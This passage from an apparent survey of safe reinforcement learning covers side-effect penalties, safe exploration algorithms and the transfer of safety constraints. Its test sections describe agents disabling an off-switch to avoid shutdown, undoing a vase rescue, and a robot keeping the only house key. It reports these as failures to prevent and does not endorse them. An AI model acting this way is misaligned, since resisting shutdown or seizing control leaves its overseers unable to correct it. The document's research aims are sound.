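| Action | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Total change |
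|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.1 | 10.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 | – |
| Push left, into the corner | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 25.3 |
| Push right | 7.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 3.4 |

The returns for doing nothing add up to 33.5, so with $\lambda = 1$ the robot loses 0.10 points for pushing the box right and 0.76 for pushing it into the corner, even though nobody specified that corners are bad.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary rewards at random. If the ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to the ability to achieve another, they might have needed an enormous number of random rewards before one happened to protect the box. Five were enough in their experiment, which supports their view that the abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together.

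### Compared with what?

Both penalties depend on the baseline. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a conveyor belt carrying a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with either penalty and this baseline took the dish off the belt.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere with the customer but can give the agent a reason to undo what it has done. In a second test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so every further step with an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. Agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Leike, Martic and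 colleagues had already warned in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that an agent might restore the default outcome in this way.

The *stepwise inaction* baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues the vase, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose an off-switch will end the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately seems to change very little. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of one point per step for staying on, the measured change is 1, whereas the difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The remedy is to predict what would follow each choice, acting or doing nothing, if the agent then did nothing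 for several more steps.

Doing nothing can also be a bad baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. The agent would then get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats, because a crash is worse. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define it for that task. Later methods also require designers to choose a baseline. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises harm relative to a reference action, which the designers either specify or take from a baseline policy.

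### Tests in small grid worlds

Leike and colleagues published the standard test for side effects in 2017. An agent has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and the shortest route pushes the box into a corner. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one per step. A separate score, hidden from the agent, also deducts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Two leading algorithms of the time learned to earn the visible reward but did badly on the hidden scores of this and similar tests.

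Krakovna and colleagues found that both relative reachability and a version of AUP solved the box problem with every baseline. A penalty based only on whether the agent could restore the baseline state failed with all of them. In their version of the room, the robot ended up on the wrong side of the box whichever way it pushed, so it always received the maximum penalty. They chose the weight $\beta$ for each test by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score. The results show that a good weight exists, but a designer without access to the hidden score might not find it.

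Turner and colleagues compared variants on five tests. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
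| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

The off-switch column shows why AUP penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that avoids being switched off can achieve more than one that accepts it, so penalising only losses doesn't discourage this. But penalising gains also discourages useful improvements. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the same baseline and also penalised gains, so the table is better evidence about those two choices than about which measure to use.

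The agent that passed every test had a perfect model of a tiny world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The results also depended on the weight $\lambda$. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it every auxiliary reward, so the agent received $1 - \lambda$ for reaching it. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal.

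Neither method scales up easily in its original form. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, or 100 million pairs for a car with 10,000 states. AUP needs only one set of estimates per auxiliary reward, but Overman and Bayati (2026) point out in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that AUP offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

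More recent methods reuse parts of these ideas. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and penalises only negative changes, the combination that failed to protect the off-switch in 2019. *Learning to Undo* (2025) trains an agent to estimate its chance of returning to safe states and adds a rollback step that reverses bad moves. Rollback is attractive in software with an undo function, but a robot that drops a vase cannot reverse the damage.

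### Objections to reversibility

Ray and colleagues accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots but reject it as a definition of safety, because it "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". A rescue robot may have to cut through a door, and a cook has to break eggs to make an omelette. This is a serious problem for a strict constraint, which forbids such actions however much people want the result.

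Krakovna and colleagues reply that a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on irreversible actions. Suppose breaking an egg and breaking a vase each reduce reachability by 0.1, walking round the vase loses the agent 2 points, and the omelette earns 50. Any $\beta$ between 20 and 500 then protects the vase and permits the omelette. But if the agent also has to sign for a parcel, which is equally irreversible and earns only one point, no value of $\beta$ both permits the signature and protects the vase. The penalty separates good irreversible actions from bad ones only by their reward. Turchetta and colleagues require the agent to be able to get back and, separately, to respect a safety constraint, so they don't rely on reversibility alone.

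Reversible events can also do harm. A power cut that lasts an hour leaves the grid as it was, but may be disastrous for a hospital. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, partly address this by considering the cost of undoing an action. In their example, a shopping agent that puts an item in a basket can undo this for one unit, whatever happens. Undoing an order that has already shipped costs at least 12 units: 10 to return the item, one to find it again and one to put it back in the basket. The item may also sell out each time the agent tries to put it back, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit.

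This is a clear improvement on a yes-or-no test. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable limit. But the cost of recovery leaves out whatever people suffer in the meantime, such as the hour without power. The cost also depends on what counts as undoing an action. If the customer only wants a refund, the item doesn't need to go back in the basket, and undoing the order never costs more than 10.

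Strictly speaking, every action is irreversible, because time passes and batteries drain. If the state includes a clock, no agent can ever return to its starting state and no policy is δ-safe. In the sushi test, the starting state was likewise out of reach whatever the agent did, so a penalty for being unable to return to it was always at its maximum and had no effect on behaviour. Relative reachability with an inaction baseline handles the clock well, since the clock also advances when the agent does nothing. For other changes, somebody has to decide which differences matter. *Revisable by Design* (2026), which is about software agents, divides actions into those with an exact inverse, those an agent can only compensate for, and those it can neither reverse nor compensate for. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from people. Both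 approaches are sensible, but they bring back some of the human judgement that a general criterion was meant to replace.

A further objection is that these methods protect the agent's own options. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) raises this objection against AUP and a related method based on future tasks. If a household robot pockets the only key to the house, it can still open the door whenever a task requires it, so its options have hardly changed, but the owner can no longer get in without the robot.

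## Exploring before the unsafe states are known

An agent may know exactly which outcomes are harmful but not which actions lead to them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One of the agent's two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent has no evidence about which is which. Any fixed choice is wrong in one of the two possible worlds, so no algorithm can guarantee better odds than a coin toss. If the agent could also stay where it is, doing so would avoid the permanent low reward but give up the high one.

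Hell is a *trap*, a state after which the agent can never perform well again. A trap doesn't have to damage the agent. The Mars rover that drove into a crater was intact, but it couldn't explore anything else.

Proofs about exploration usually assume that the environment has no traps, but some instead compare the agent with the best policy available from its current state. By that measure, an agent stuck in a trap where all actions are equally bad performs perfectly, because no policy could do better.

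### Why trying everything ends badly

Even this lenient measure can require fatal amounts of exploration, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved. They call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available from its current position:

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

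Here $h_t$ is everything that has happened before step $t$. The condition has to hold in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, because the agent doesn't know which one it is in.

The theorem's one assumption about the true environment is that no course of action yields nearly the maximum reward forever, where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. Under it, for any event, including the agent's destruction, it is certain that either the event eventually happens or the agent eventually runs out of recognisable opportunities to make it happen with more than a negligible probability.

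To see why, suppose the agent tries some dangerous manoeuvre 50 times and then never again. Another environment could behave identically until the 51st attempt and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart and has to do well in both, so it must try again. The same argument applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the chance that it is still intact is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent that already earned almost the maximum would have no reason to make another attempt.

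Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction. They argue that for an advanced agent in the real world, this would mean a huge loss of ability. The word fits simpler machines less well, since a factory robot arm behind a barrier can't strike anyone but can still assemble widgets. The theorem is compatible with such engineering, but it implies that something other than the agent's own caution must remove the danger.

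An agent can also be cautious by giving up asymptotic optimality. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action on the first step is worthwhile. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its estimate of the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another try would lose more reward than it is expected to gain. The agent therefore stops exploring, at the risk of missing a reward twice as large. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in a dangerous world.

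### Certifying nearby states

To explore further without risking failure, the agent needs to know how untried states relate to familiar ones. It might know, for example, a limit on how much safety can change between neighboring states. Suppose a robot stands at the left end of a line of cells. Each cell has a safety value, and a value below 0 means failure. The robot measures 0.6 in its own cell and knows that safety changes by at most 0.2 from one cell to the next. The value $k$ cells away is then at least $0.6 - 0.2k$, which reaches 0 at $k = 3$. The robot can therefore certify the next three cells as safe without entering them. If it then measures 0.5 in the third of these cells, it can certify two more.

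The certificate depends on the assumed rate. If safety can really change by 0.4 per cell, the three certified cells might have values of 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, so the last two would be failures. With the correct rate, the robot would have certified only the first cell. Assuming too high a rate is safe but slows exploration, and with any rate above 0.6 the robot would never leave its starting cell.

Turchetta and colleagues built this reasoning into an algorithm called SafeMDP. It certifies a state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the region it already considers safe satisfies

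$$l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h,$$

where $L$ is the highest rate of change, $d$ is the distance between the states and $h$ is the safety threshold. The lower bound $l(s')$ allows for measurement error. It comes from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates the safety of every state and gives a margin of error, which is smaller near past measurements. If the robot's measurement of 0.6 could be off by 0.1, then $l$ is 0.5 and the robot can certify only two cells.

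One such state $s'$ is enough, and SafeMDP never withdraws a certificate. In the example with a true rate of 0.4, the robot would measure 0.2 in the first cell, which is twice the drop that the assumed rate allows. The second cell would still count as safe because of the original 0.6. An engineer using this rule should therefore check whether neighbouring measurements differ by more than the assumed rate allows, and stop the robot if they do.

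Like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, the robot must also be able to get back. If the second cell lay at the bottom of a slope too steep to climb, the robot would be unharmed there but stuck. SafeMDP therefore enters a state only if it can get there and back through certified states. Among the states it can visit, it considers those where a good measurement could enlarge the safe region and chooses the most uncertain one.

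Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeMDP never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores everything it could safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy. The proof requires a safe starting region, a safety function at least as smooth as the algorithm assumes, and known, deterministic movements.

SafeMDP was tested on a map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a hill the rover couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave. In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version that ignored the return route soon got stuck. A version that ignored the limit on slopes went over the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe climb. A third version was safe but didn't check whether a measurement could enlarge the safe region, and it explored only a small part of the map.

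The experiment used much narrower margins of error than the theorem requires. The theorem sets the margin at $\sqrt{\beta}$ standard deviations, with

$$\beta = 2B + 300\,\gamma \log^3(t/\delta).$$

$B$ limits how irregular the safety function can be, $\gamma$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about it, and $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of failure. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 5\%$, the first measurement would need a margin of about 90 standard deviations. Turchetta and colleagues used $\beta = 2$, a margin of 1.4 standard deviations, to show that less caution can be enough in practice. A normally distributed value falls more than 1.4 standard deviations below its mean about 8% of the time. They also had to tune the model to make exploration both safe and useful, so the result supports the method more than the guarantee.

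### Learning from a safer place

States that are far apart can also give information about each other. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) gives the example of Philippe Petit, who walked a tightrope between two skyscrapers in 1974. Anyone planning such a walk would first practise on a similar rope a few feet above the ground.

Designers using the Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm specify which actions are immediately dangerous in which states. They also supply a number $\Delta$ for every two state-action pairs, which limits how much the probabilities of corresponding outcomes can differ. If $\Delta = 0$ for a step on a low rope and the same step on a high one, the agent can learn as much about that step by practising on the low rope as by walking on the high one. The agent still has to work out which actions lead to danger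 later, such as a step that makes it lose its balance.

Before the agent takes a step on the high rope, it has to know every possible outcome of that step. No amount of practice can rule out arbitrarily rare outcomes, so Roderick and colleagues assume that every possible outcome has a probability of at least $\tau$, which is known. If $\tau$ is 5%, an outcome has at least a 99% chance of appearing in 90 practice steps. If $\tau$ is 0.1%, the same chance takes about 4,600 steps. They also require $\Delta \le \tau/4$ for the pairs the agent relies on, so that any outcome on the high rope has a probability of at least $3\tau/4$ on the low one. Wind that blows only at height would make the analogy invalid, because the walker could fall in a way that never happened during practice.

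Under these and a few other assumptions, ASE has a high probability of never taking a dangerous action, however long it runs. It also takes only a limited number of steps that are clearly worse than those of the best safe policy. To save time, ASE plans an optimistic route to its goal and tries only the actions it needs to certify that route as safe.

Roderick and colleagues tested it on a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous cells, and on a platform game in which jumping off an edge could doom the agent before it landed. The table shows the average number of unsafe states each method reached. MBIE is an optimistic method that explores only where a good route might lie.

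| Method | Island grid | Platform game |
|---|---|---|
| MBIE | 85 | 83 |
| R-MAX | 5,016 | 542 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 915 | 768 |
| ASE | 0 | 0 |

All of these methods could use the analogies. Versions of R-MAX and epsilon-greedy that stayed inside the certified set also avoided every unsafe state, but they took many more poor steps than ASE before they learned the task. The safety therefore came from the certified set, and ASE learned faster because it planned a route first. Both environments were small and had a finite number of states.

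### Stopping before the violation

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, allow for the possibility that the agent reaches a state where it can't certify any action. Their algorithm, MASE, learns an estimate $\mu(s,a)$ of each action's cost and a margin of error $\Gamma(s,a)$. The agent may take an action only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a) \le b,$$

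where $b$ is the current limit. If the limit is 0.3, the agent may take an action with an estimated cost of 0.1 ± 0.1, but not one with 0.2 ± 0.2, even though the second may well be safe. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop, which returns it to the start.

The agent then receives a penalty for the action that led to the stop. If that action led to state $s'$, the agent's reward for it becomes

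$$-\frac{c}{\min_a \Gamma(s',a)}.$$

With $c = 1$, the agent loses 2 points if the smallest margin is 0.5 and 20 points if it is 0.05. Early in training, the margins are wide and many stops are unnecessary, so the penalties are small. The penalties grow as the estimates become more precise, and MASE updates those it has already stored. The agent can thus learn to avoid a dangerous situation before any violation occurs. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are accurate enough, $c$ is large enough, and the best policy leaves some safety margin, the penalties don't change which policy is best.

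The emergency stop is a strong assumption because it must work from every state. A moving car's brakes, for example, can't prevent a crash once the car is too close to the wall. If a stop always worked, the backward reachable tube would contain only the failure set, and we wouldn't need to work out when failure becomes unavoidable. The assumption is realistic for a slow robot that can switch off safely. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that human intervention can be too expensive in hazardous places, and suggest that the agent could learn its own way back.

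On two Safety Gym tasks in which the obstacles stayed in the same places, MASE stayed within the cost limit in every training episode. The limit was 20 per episode, so the robot could still enter danger zones. CPO and a Lagrangian method exceeded the limit repeatedly, and Sauté RL, which is designed for strict limits, exceeded it in some episodes. After training, MASE earned less reward than the other methods.

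MASE made an emergency stop in 154 of 500 episodes with the Point robot and in 397 of 500 with the Car. Even in the last 100 episodes, it stopped the Point 24 times and the Car 46 times. Another method, which stopped episodes immediately after a violation instead of before it, earned about as much reward as MASE but broke the limit in most episodes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) replaces the emergency stop with a simple backup controller. The designers must supply the controller and a region where it can keep the system indefinitely. The agent learns a model of the dynamics and, before each action, predicts whether the controller could still return the system to that region. If the prediction is too uncertain, the controller takes over.

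At the end of training, this method had no violations on any of ten control tasks. On seven of them, it earned the highest reward of the methods that were always safe. On one obstacle course it earned 22.9 points, while a Lagrangian method earned 34.2 but was never safe. However, some violations occurred early in training, when the agent knew least and the model's margins of error were not yet reliable. The guarantee covers only the period after that.

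In the tenth task, which used a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, the controller overrode the agent at every step. The robot earned all 1,000 points available for staying upright, but the learned policy contributed nothing. The formal guarantee was also fairly weak, because a risk of up to 0.01% per step can add up to 10% over an episode of 1,000 steps.

### Asking a mentor

An agent that can't tell whether an action is safe could ask someone who knows. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor do all its exploring. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn a lot from the mentor's actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over control approaches zero, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

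Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in grids of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more points than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. The researchers note that only its exploration is safe. When Mentee acts on its own, it can still generalise badly and destroy itself.

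In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model an agent that can ask a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes them and learns only from the mentor's answers. They first prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero, catastrophe becomes almost certain in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

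The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action. When the agent asks in one section, it learns nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action has a risk of at most 1 in 20,000, but there are about 450,000 of them, so the agent has roughly a 1 in 80,000 chance of surviving.

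Such a world has no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues also prove a positive result for mentors whose policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary algorithm could learn from examples. They add an assumption called *local generalisation*:

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\|s - s'\|.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. If the mentor chose an action in state $s'$, taking that action in a similar state $s$ is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in $s$.

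The agent proposes an action and looks for a similar state in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it usually acts on its own. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. Suppose the mentor coasted when the car was 30 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second. At 29.5 metres and the same speed, the agent may coast too. At 14 metres, if the mentor has never coasted in a similar state, the agent asks first. The agent learns the mentor's policy well enough to make few mistakes, and the similarity requirement keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

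As the run gets longer, the agent's total additional risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even with infinitely many possible states. Earlier guarantees of this kind required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one of them.

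The amount of help can still be enormous. Under the 2025 bounds, halving the share of steps on which the agent asks for help requires a run 64 times as long if the state has two variables, like the car's, and about four million times as long if it has ten. These are upper bounds, so an agent may need much less help in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

Local generalisation also depends on how the designers describe the states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres wide and the other 3.1. Both probably carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, a good description would have to treat the two spots as very different. The agent needs only a way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, not the full description.

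The model also assumes that the mentor answers before anything else happens. This is realistic for a surgical robot that can pause, but a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 30 metres if its mentor takes two seconds to answer. The mentor must also be safe, because the agent learns to be only about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use an agent for the task.

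Letting the mentor intervene only when necessary, as Saunders and colleagues did in their Atari experiments, would disturb the agent less. Cohen and colleagues think this is the better choice if the mentor can recognise danger in time. But in complex environments, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and then fail to recognise the danger when the agent tries it.

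### Choosing among the assumptions

The table compares what the designers have to supply and how each method can fail.

| Method | What the designers supply | What the theory promises | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | A safe starting region, the effects of actions, and a limit on how fast safety changes | A high probability of never entering an unsafe state | Safety changes faster than assumed |
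| ASE | A safe starting region, the immediate dangers, analogies, and the smallest probability of any outcome | A high probability of never taking a dangerous action | Practice differs from the real task |
| MASE | Valid margins of error and an emergency stop | A high probability of never exceeding the limit | The margins are too narrow or the stop fails |
| Recovery-based shielding | A backup controller and a region where it works | A limited risk once the model is reliable | The model is still unreliable early in training |
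| Mentee | A mentor and a set of possible worlds that includes the true one | Reward that eventually at least matches the mentor's | The agent generalises badly when acting alone |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | A safe mentor, a learnable family of policies, and a measure of similarity | Vanishing additional risk compared with the mentor | Similar states need different actions |

MASE is attractive for a slow robot that can switch off anywhere, because the designers don't need to know how the robot moves. A car needs something closer to a backup controller, since its ability to stop depends on its speed. SafeMDP suits terrain that changes gradually, but a sheer cliff violates its main assumption.

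Designers can test some of these assumptions without risking the failure they want to prevent. They can try an emergency stop at low speed, or compare the two tightropes while the walker wears a harness. They can also hide some of the mentor's past answers and check how often the agent would have acted without asking and chosen differently from the mentor. But these tests can easily miss rare failures, just as a sample of labelled steps can.

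## Whether a definition carries over to new tasks

Certifying states one by one or asking a mentor thousands of questions takes a lot of work, which is easier to justify if the agent can use the same definition of danger in its next job. Ray and colleagues conjecture that learned constraints will transfer to new tasks more successfully than learned rewards, but they did not test this. They point out that a reward function learned for assembling widgets may contain very little about how to assemble doodads, whereas a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" is relevant whatever the robot is building.

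*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related argument that a learned constraint continues to rule out a behaviour in a new environment, while a learned punishment may or may not stop it, depending on the dynamics and the other rewards there.

A rule can apply to a new task even if the learned version of it is inaccurate there. Suppose a robot learned not to strike people in training where everyone stood beside its workbench. If its next job is to fetch parts from a high shelf, it may meet someone on a ladder, and a network that was not trained on such cases may not detect the danger.

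The new task may also differ in more than its goal. For the robot arm, there are four kinds of change:

- **Goal:** it assembles doodads instead of widgets.
- **Dynamics:** it carries a heavier tool and takes longer to stop.
- **Sensors:** a camera replaces its laser scanner.
- **Meaning of harm:** it now gives physiotherapy and has to press on patients, so contact alone is no longer a failure.

### A new goal

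The backward reachable tube stays the same when the goal changes, because computing it doesn't involve the reward. The coarse car is certain to crash from five cells away at speed 4, whether it is parking or delivering parcels.

A penalty carries over less well because the agent weighs it against the reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and failure within ten steps, Thomas and colleagues' bound requires a one-off penalty above 10.6. Suppose the designers choose 11 and keep it for a new task with rewards of up to 10 per step. An unsafe shortcut that gives a reward of 10 on each of ten steps is worth 95.6 after discounting, and the penalty removes only 9.9 of that. The agent therefore prefers the shortcut to a safe action that gives no reward. The penalty would have to exceed 105.7 to prevent this.

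Sometimes no single penalty works for two tasks, as Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. For example, the delivery robot's critical penalty doubles from 50 to 100 when the reward for the risky route rises from 10 to 15.

Lindner and colleagues also show that inferring a reward from a safe expert can produce an unsafe agent. Taking the risky route on 40% of trips is optimal only if the reward makes the two routes equally good. But then taking the risky route every time is also optimal, so the robot could do that and crash on one trip in ten.

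CoCoRL learns a set of safe policies from demonstrators who obey the same constraints but may have different, unknown goals. It describes each demonstrator's behaviour by a few averages and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of them. If two policies stay within the cost limits, any mixture of them does too, because its costs lie between theirs. For a new goal, the agent chooses the best policy whose averages match those of some mixture of the demonstrators' policies.

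Suppose one demonstrator averages 0.04 crashes per trip and never drives on the pavement, while another never crashes but spends two minutes per trip on the pavement. An even mixture of the two, with 0.02 crashes and one minute, is safe whatever the true limits are. A policy with 0.04 crashes and two minutes might break a limit on the two combined, so the robot has to avoid it. The robot also has to avoid a policy with 0.01 crashes and half a minute, because CoCoRL doesn't assume that less time on the pavement is safer. Adding a demonstrator who stays at home, with no crashes and no time on the pavement, would allow the robot to use this policy.

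Lindner and colleagues prove that the set is as large as it can be without risking a violation. The demonstrators must be safe but needn't be good at their tasks. Finding the best policy for a new goal is harder. When the true safe set has four corners, 349 demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of losing no reward, provided that the demonstrators are optimal, rewards are linear in the same averages, and new goals resemble the old ones. The number of demonstrations needed rises quickly with more corners.

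In grid worlds and a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned constraints that transferred safely to new tasks. Methods that inferred a reward often performed badly and learned unsafe policies. CoCoRL's safety proof assumes that the dynamics stay the same, because the same policy may crash more often in a vehicle with weaker brakes.

A safety filter can also serve many goals. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers need to compute it only once, as long as the dynamics and the failure set stay the same. A perfect filter doesn't limit performance on any of these goals, because it never changes the actions of the best policy that never fails.

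The experiments support the claim about performance but don't test reuse. The two tasks had different failure sets. In one, a simulated car had to reach a goal without hitting pillars or crossing a square wall. In the other, it had to drive around a circle inside a wall, with no pillars.

Oh and colleagues compared two filters. One simulated each proposed action, followed by a fallback policy, and checked whether the car could still stop safely. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs per task. The other used a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than with CPO or with ordinary training that ended each episode at a violation.

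### What safe demonstrations reveal

Changes in dynamics cause more trouble, especially for constraints learned from demonstrations. A safe driver never hits the wall, but also never travels at speed 4 when the wall is five cells away, because a crash would then be certain. A learner can't tell from recordings alone whether the driver was avoiding only the wall or every state from which a crash is certain.

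Qadri and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. They first prove that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the tube lead to the same best policies. A policy that enters the tube can't reliably avoid failure afterwards, so a ban on failure already rules out such a policy.

They then analyse one round of the constraint-learning game designed by Kim and colleagues. A learner with no constraint acts with some randomness, so it visits every state. The expert also acts with some randomness, but visits only the states outside the tube. Let $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ be the shares of time that the learner and the expert spend in state $s$. The cost function that best tells them apart is

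$$\hat{c}(s) = \log\frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}.$$

If the learner spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the cost is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The expert spends no time in the tube, so the cost is infinite there and nowhere else.

The proof assumes perfect optimisation and an expert who visits every safe state. The second assumption is unrealistic for a single task, but demonstrations of many tasks come closer to satisfying it. If the demonstrations still miss some safe states, the learned set may be larger than the tube, as in the courtyard, where the expert had no reason to enter some harmless squares.

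Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that steers around a round obstacle. They used two versions of the car, an agile one and a clumsy one, and the agile one could change its speed and direction about twice as quickly. They trained experts on about 200 combinations of start and goal, learned a constraint for each version, and compared each constraint with a tube computed on a grid of eight million cells.

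Each learned constraint roughly matched the tube of the car that provided the demonstrations, and Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in those demonstrations. The clumsy car had a larger tube than the agile car, whose tube was hardly larger than the obstacle itself. Earlier studies often used agile systems, which may have given the impression that such methods recover the failure set.

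### Changing the brakes

The coarse car's ordinary brakes reduce its speed by 1 at each step. From speed 4, it moves 3, 2, 1 and 0 cells, six in total. With brakes twice as strong, it moves 2 and then 0 cells. The table gives the greatest distance from the wall, in cells, at which a crash is certain.

| Speed | Ordinary brakes | Brakes twice as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
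| 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

With the stronger brakes, a crash is certain from 7 states in front of the wall instead of 20. If the engineer fits these brakes but keeps the old boundary, the filter forbids 13 states from which the car could stop. At speed 4, it keeps the car at least seven cells from the wall when three would be enough.

Using the boundary for a car with strong brakes on a car with ordinary brakes is dangerous. Suppose a car with ordinary brakes is seven cells from the wall at speed 4, and the agent chooses to coast, which would leave the car three cells from the wall. The filter allows this because strong brakes could then stop the car in two cells. But ordinary brakes only slow it to speed 3, so it moves three more cells and hits the wall.

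The crash happens because the engineer uses the borrowed boundary as the final check. Qadri and colleagues analyse a different approach, in which the new system treats the borrowed set as a failure set and plans around it using its own dynamics. The ordinary car then has to avoid the strong car's seven states as well as the wall. Working backwards from those seven states with ordinary brakes adds 13, which gives exactly the 20 states in the ordinary car's tube, so the car is safe again.

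Qadri and colleagues conclude that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one makes the new system too cautious. The car is a counterexample. If the new system couldn't escape from any of the states the constraint forbids, avoiding them doesn't make it too cautious.

A set of unsafe states defined for one system can be too restrictive for a more agile one. If a car with strong brakes plans around the 20 states that are unsafe for an ordinary car, it avoids 13 of them unnecessarily. If it starts in one of those 13, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

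### Recovering something that transfers

If the failure set is known, engineers can keep it and compute a new tube whenever the dynamics change. If they have only demonstrations, Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For the two cars, those are the seven states forbidden for the strong car. Adding a car that can stop instantly would leave only the wall forbidden.

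They also suggest learning the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics. If the car's constraint can depend on distance but not on speed, a driver who parks one cell from the wall shows that this distance is allowed, so only the wall remains forbidden. Choosing suitable features without knowing the constraint is the harder part.

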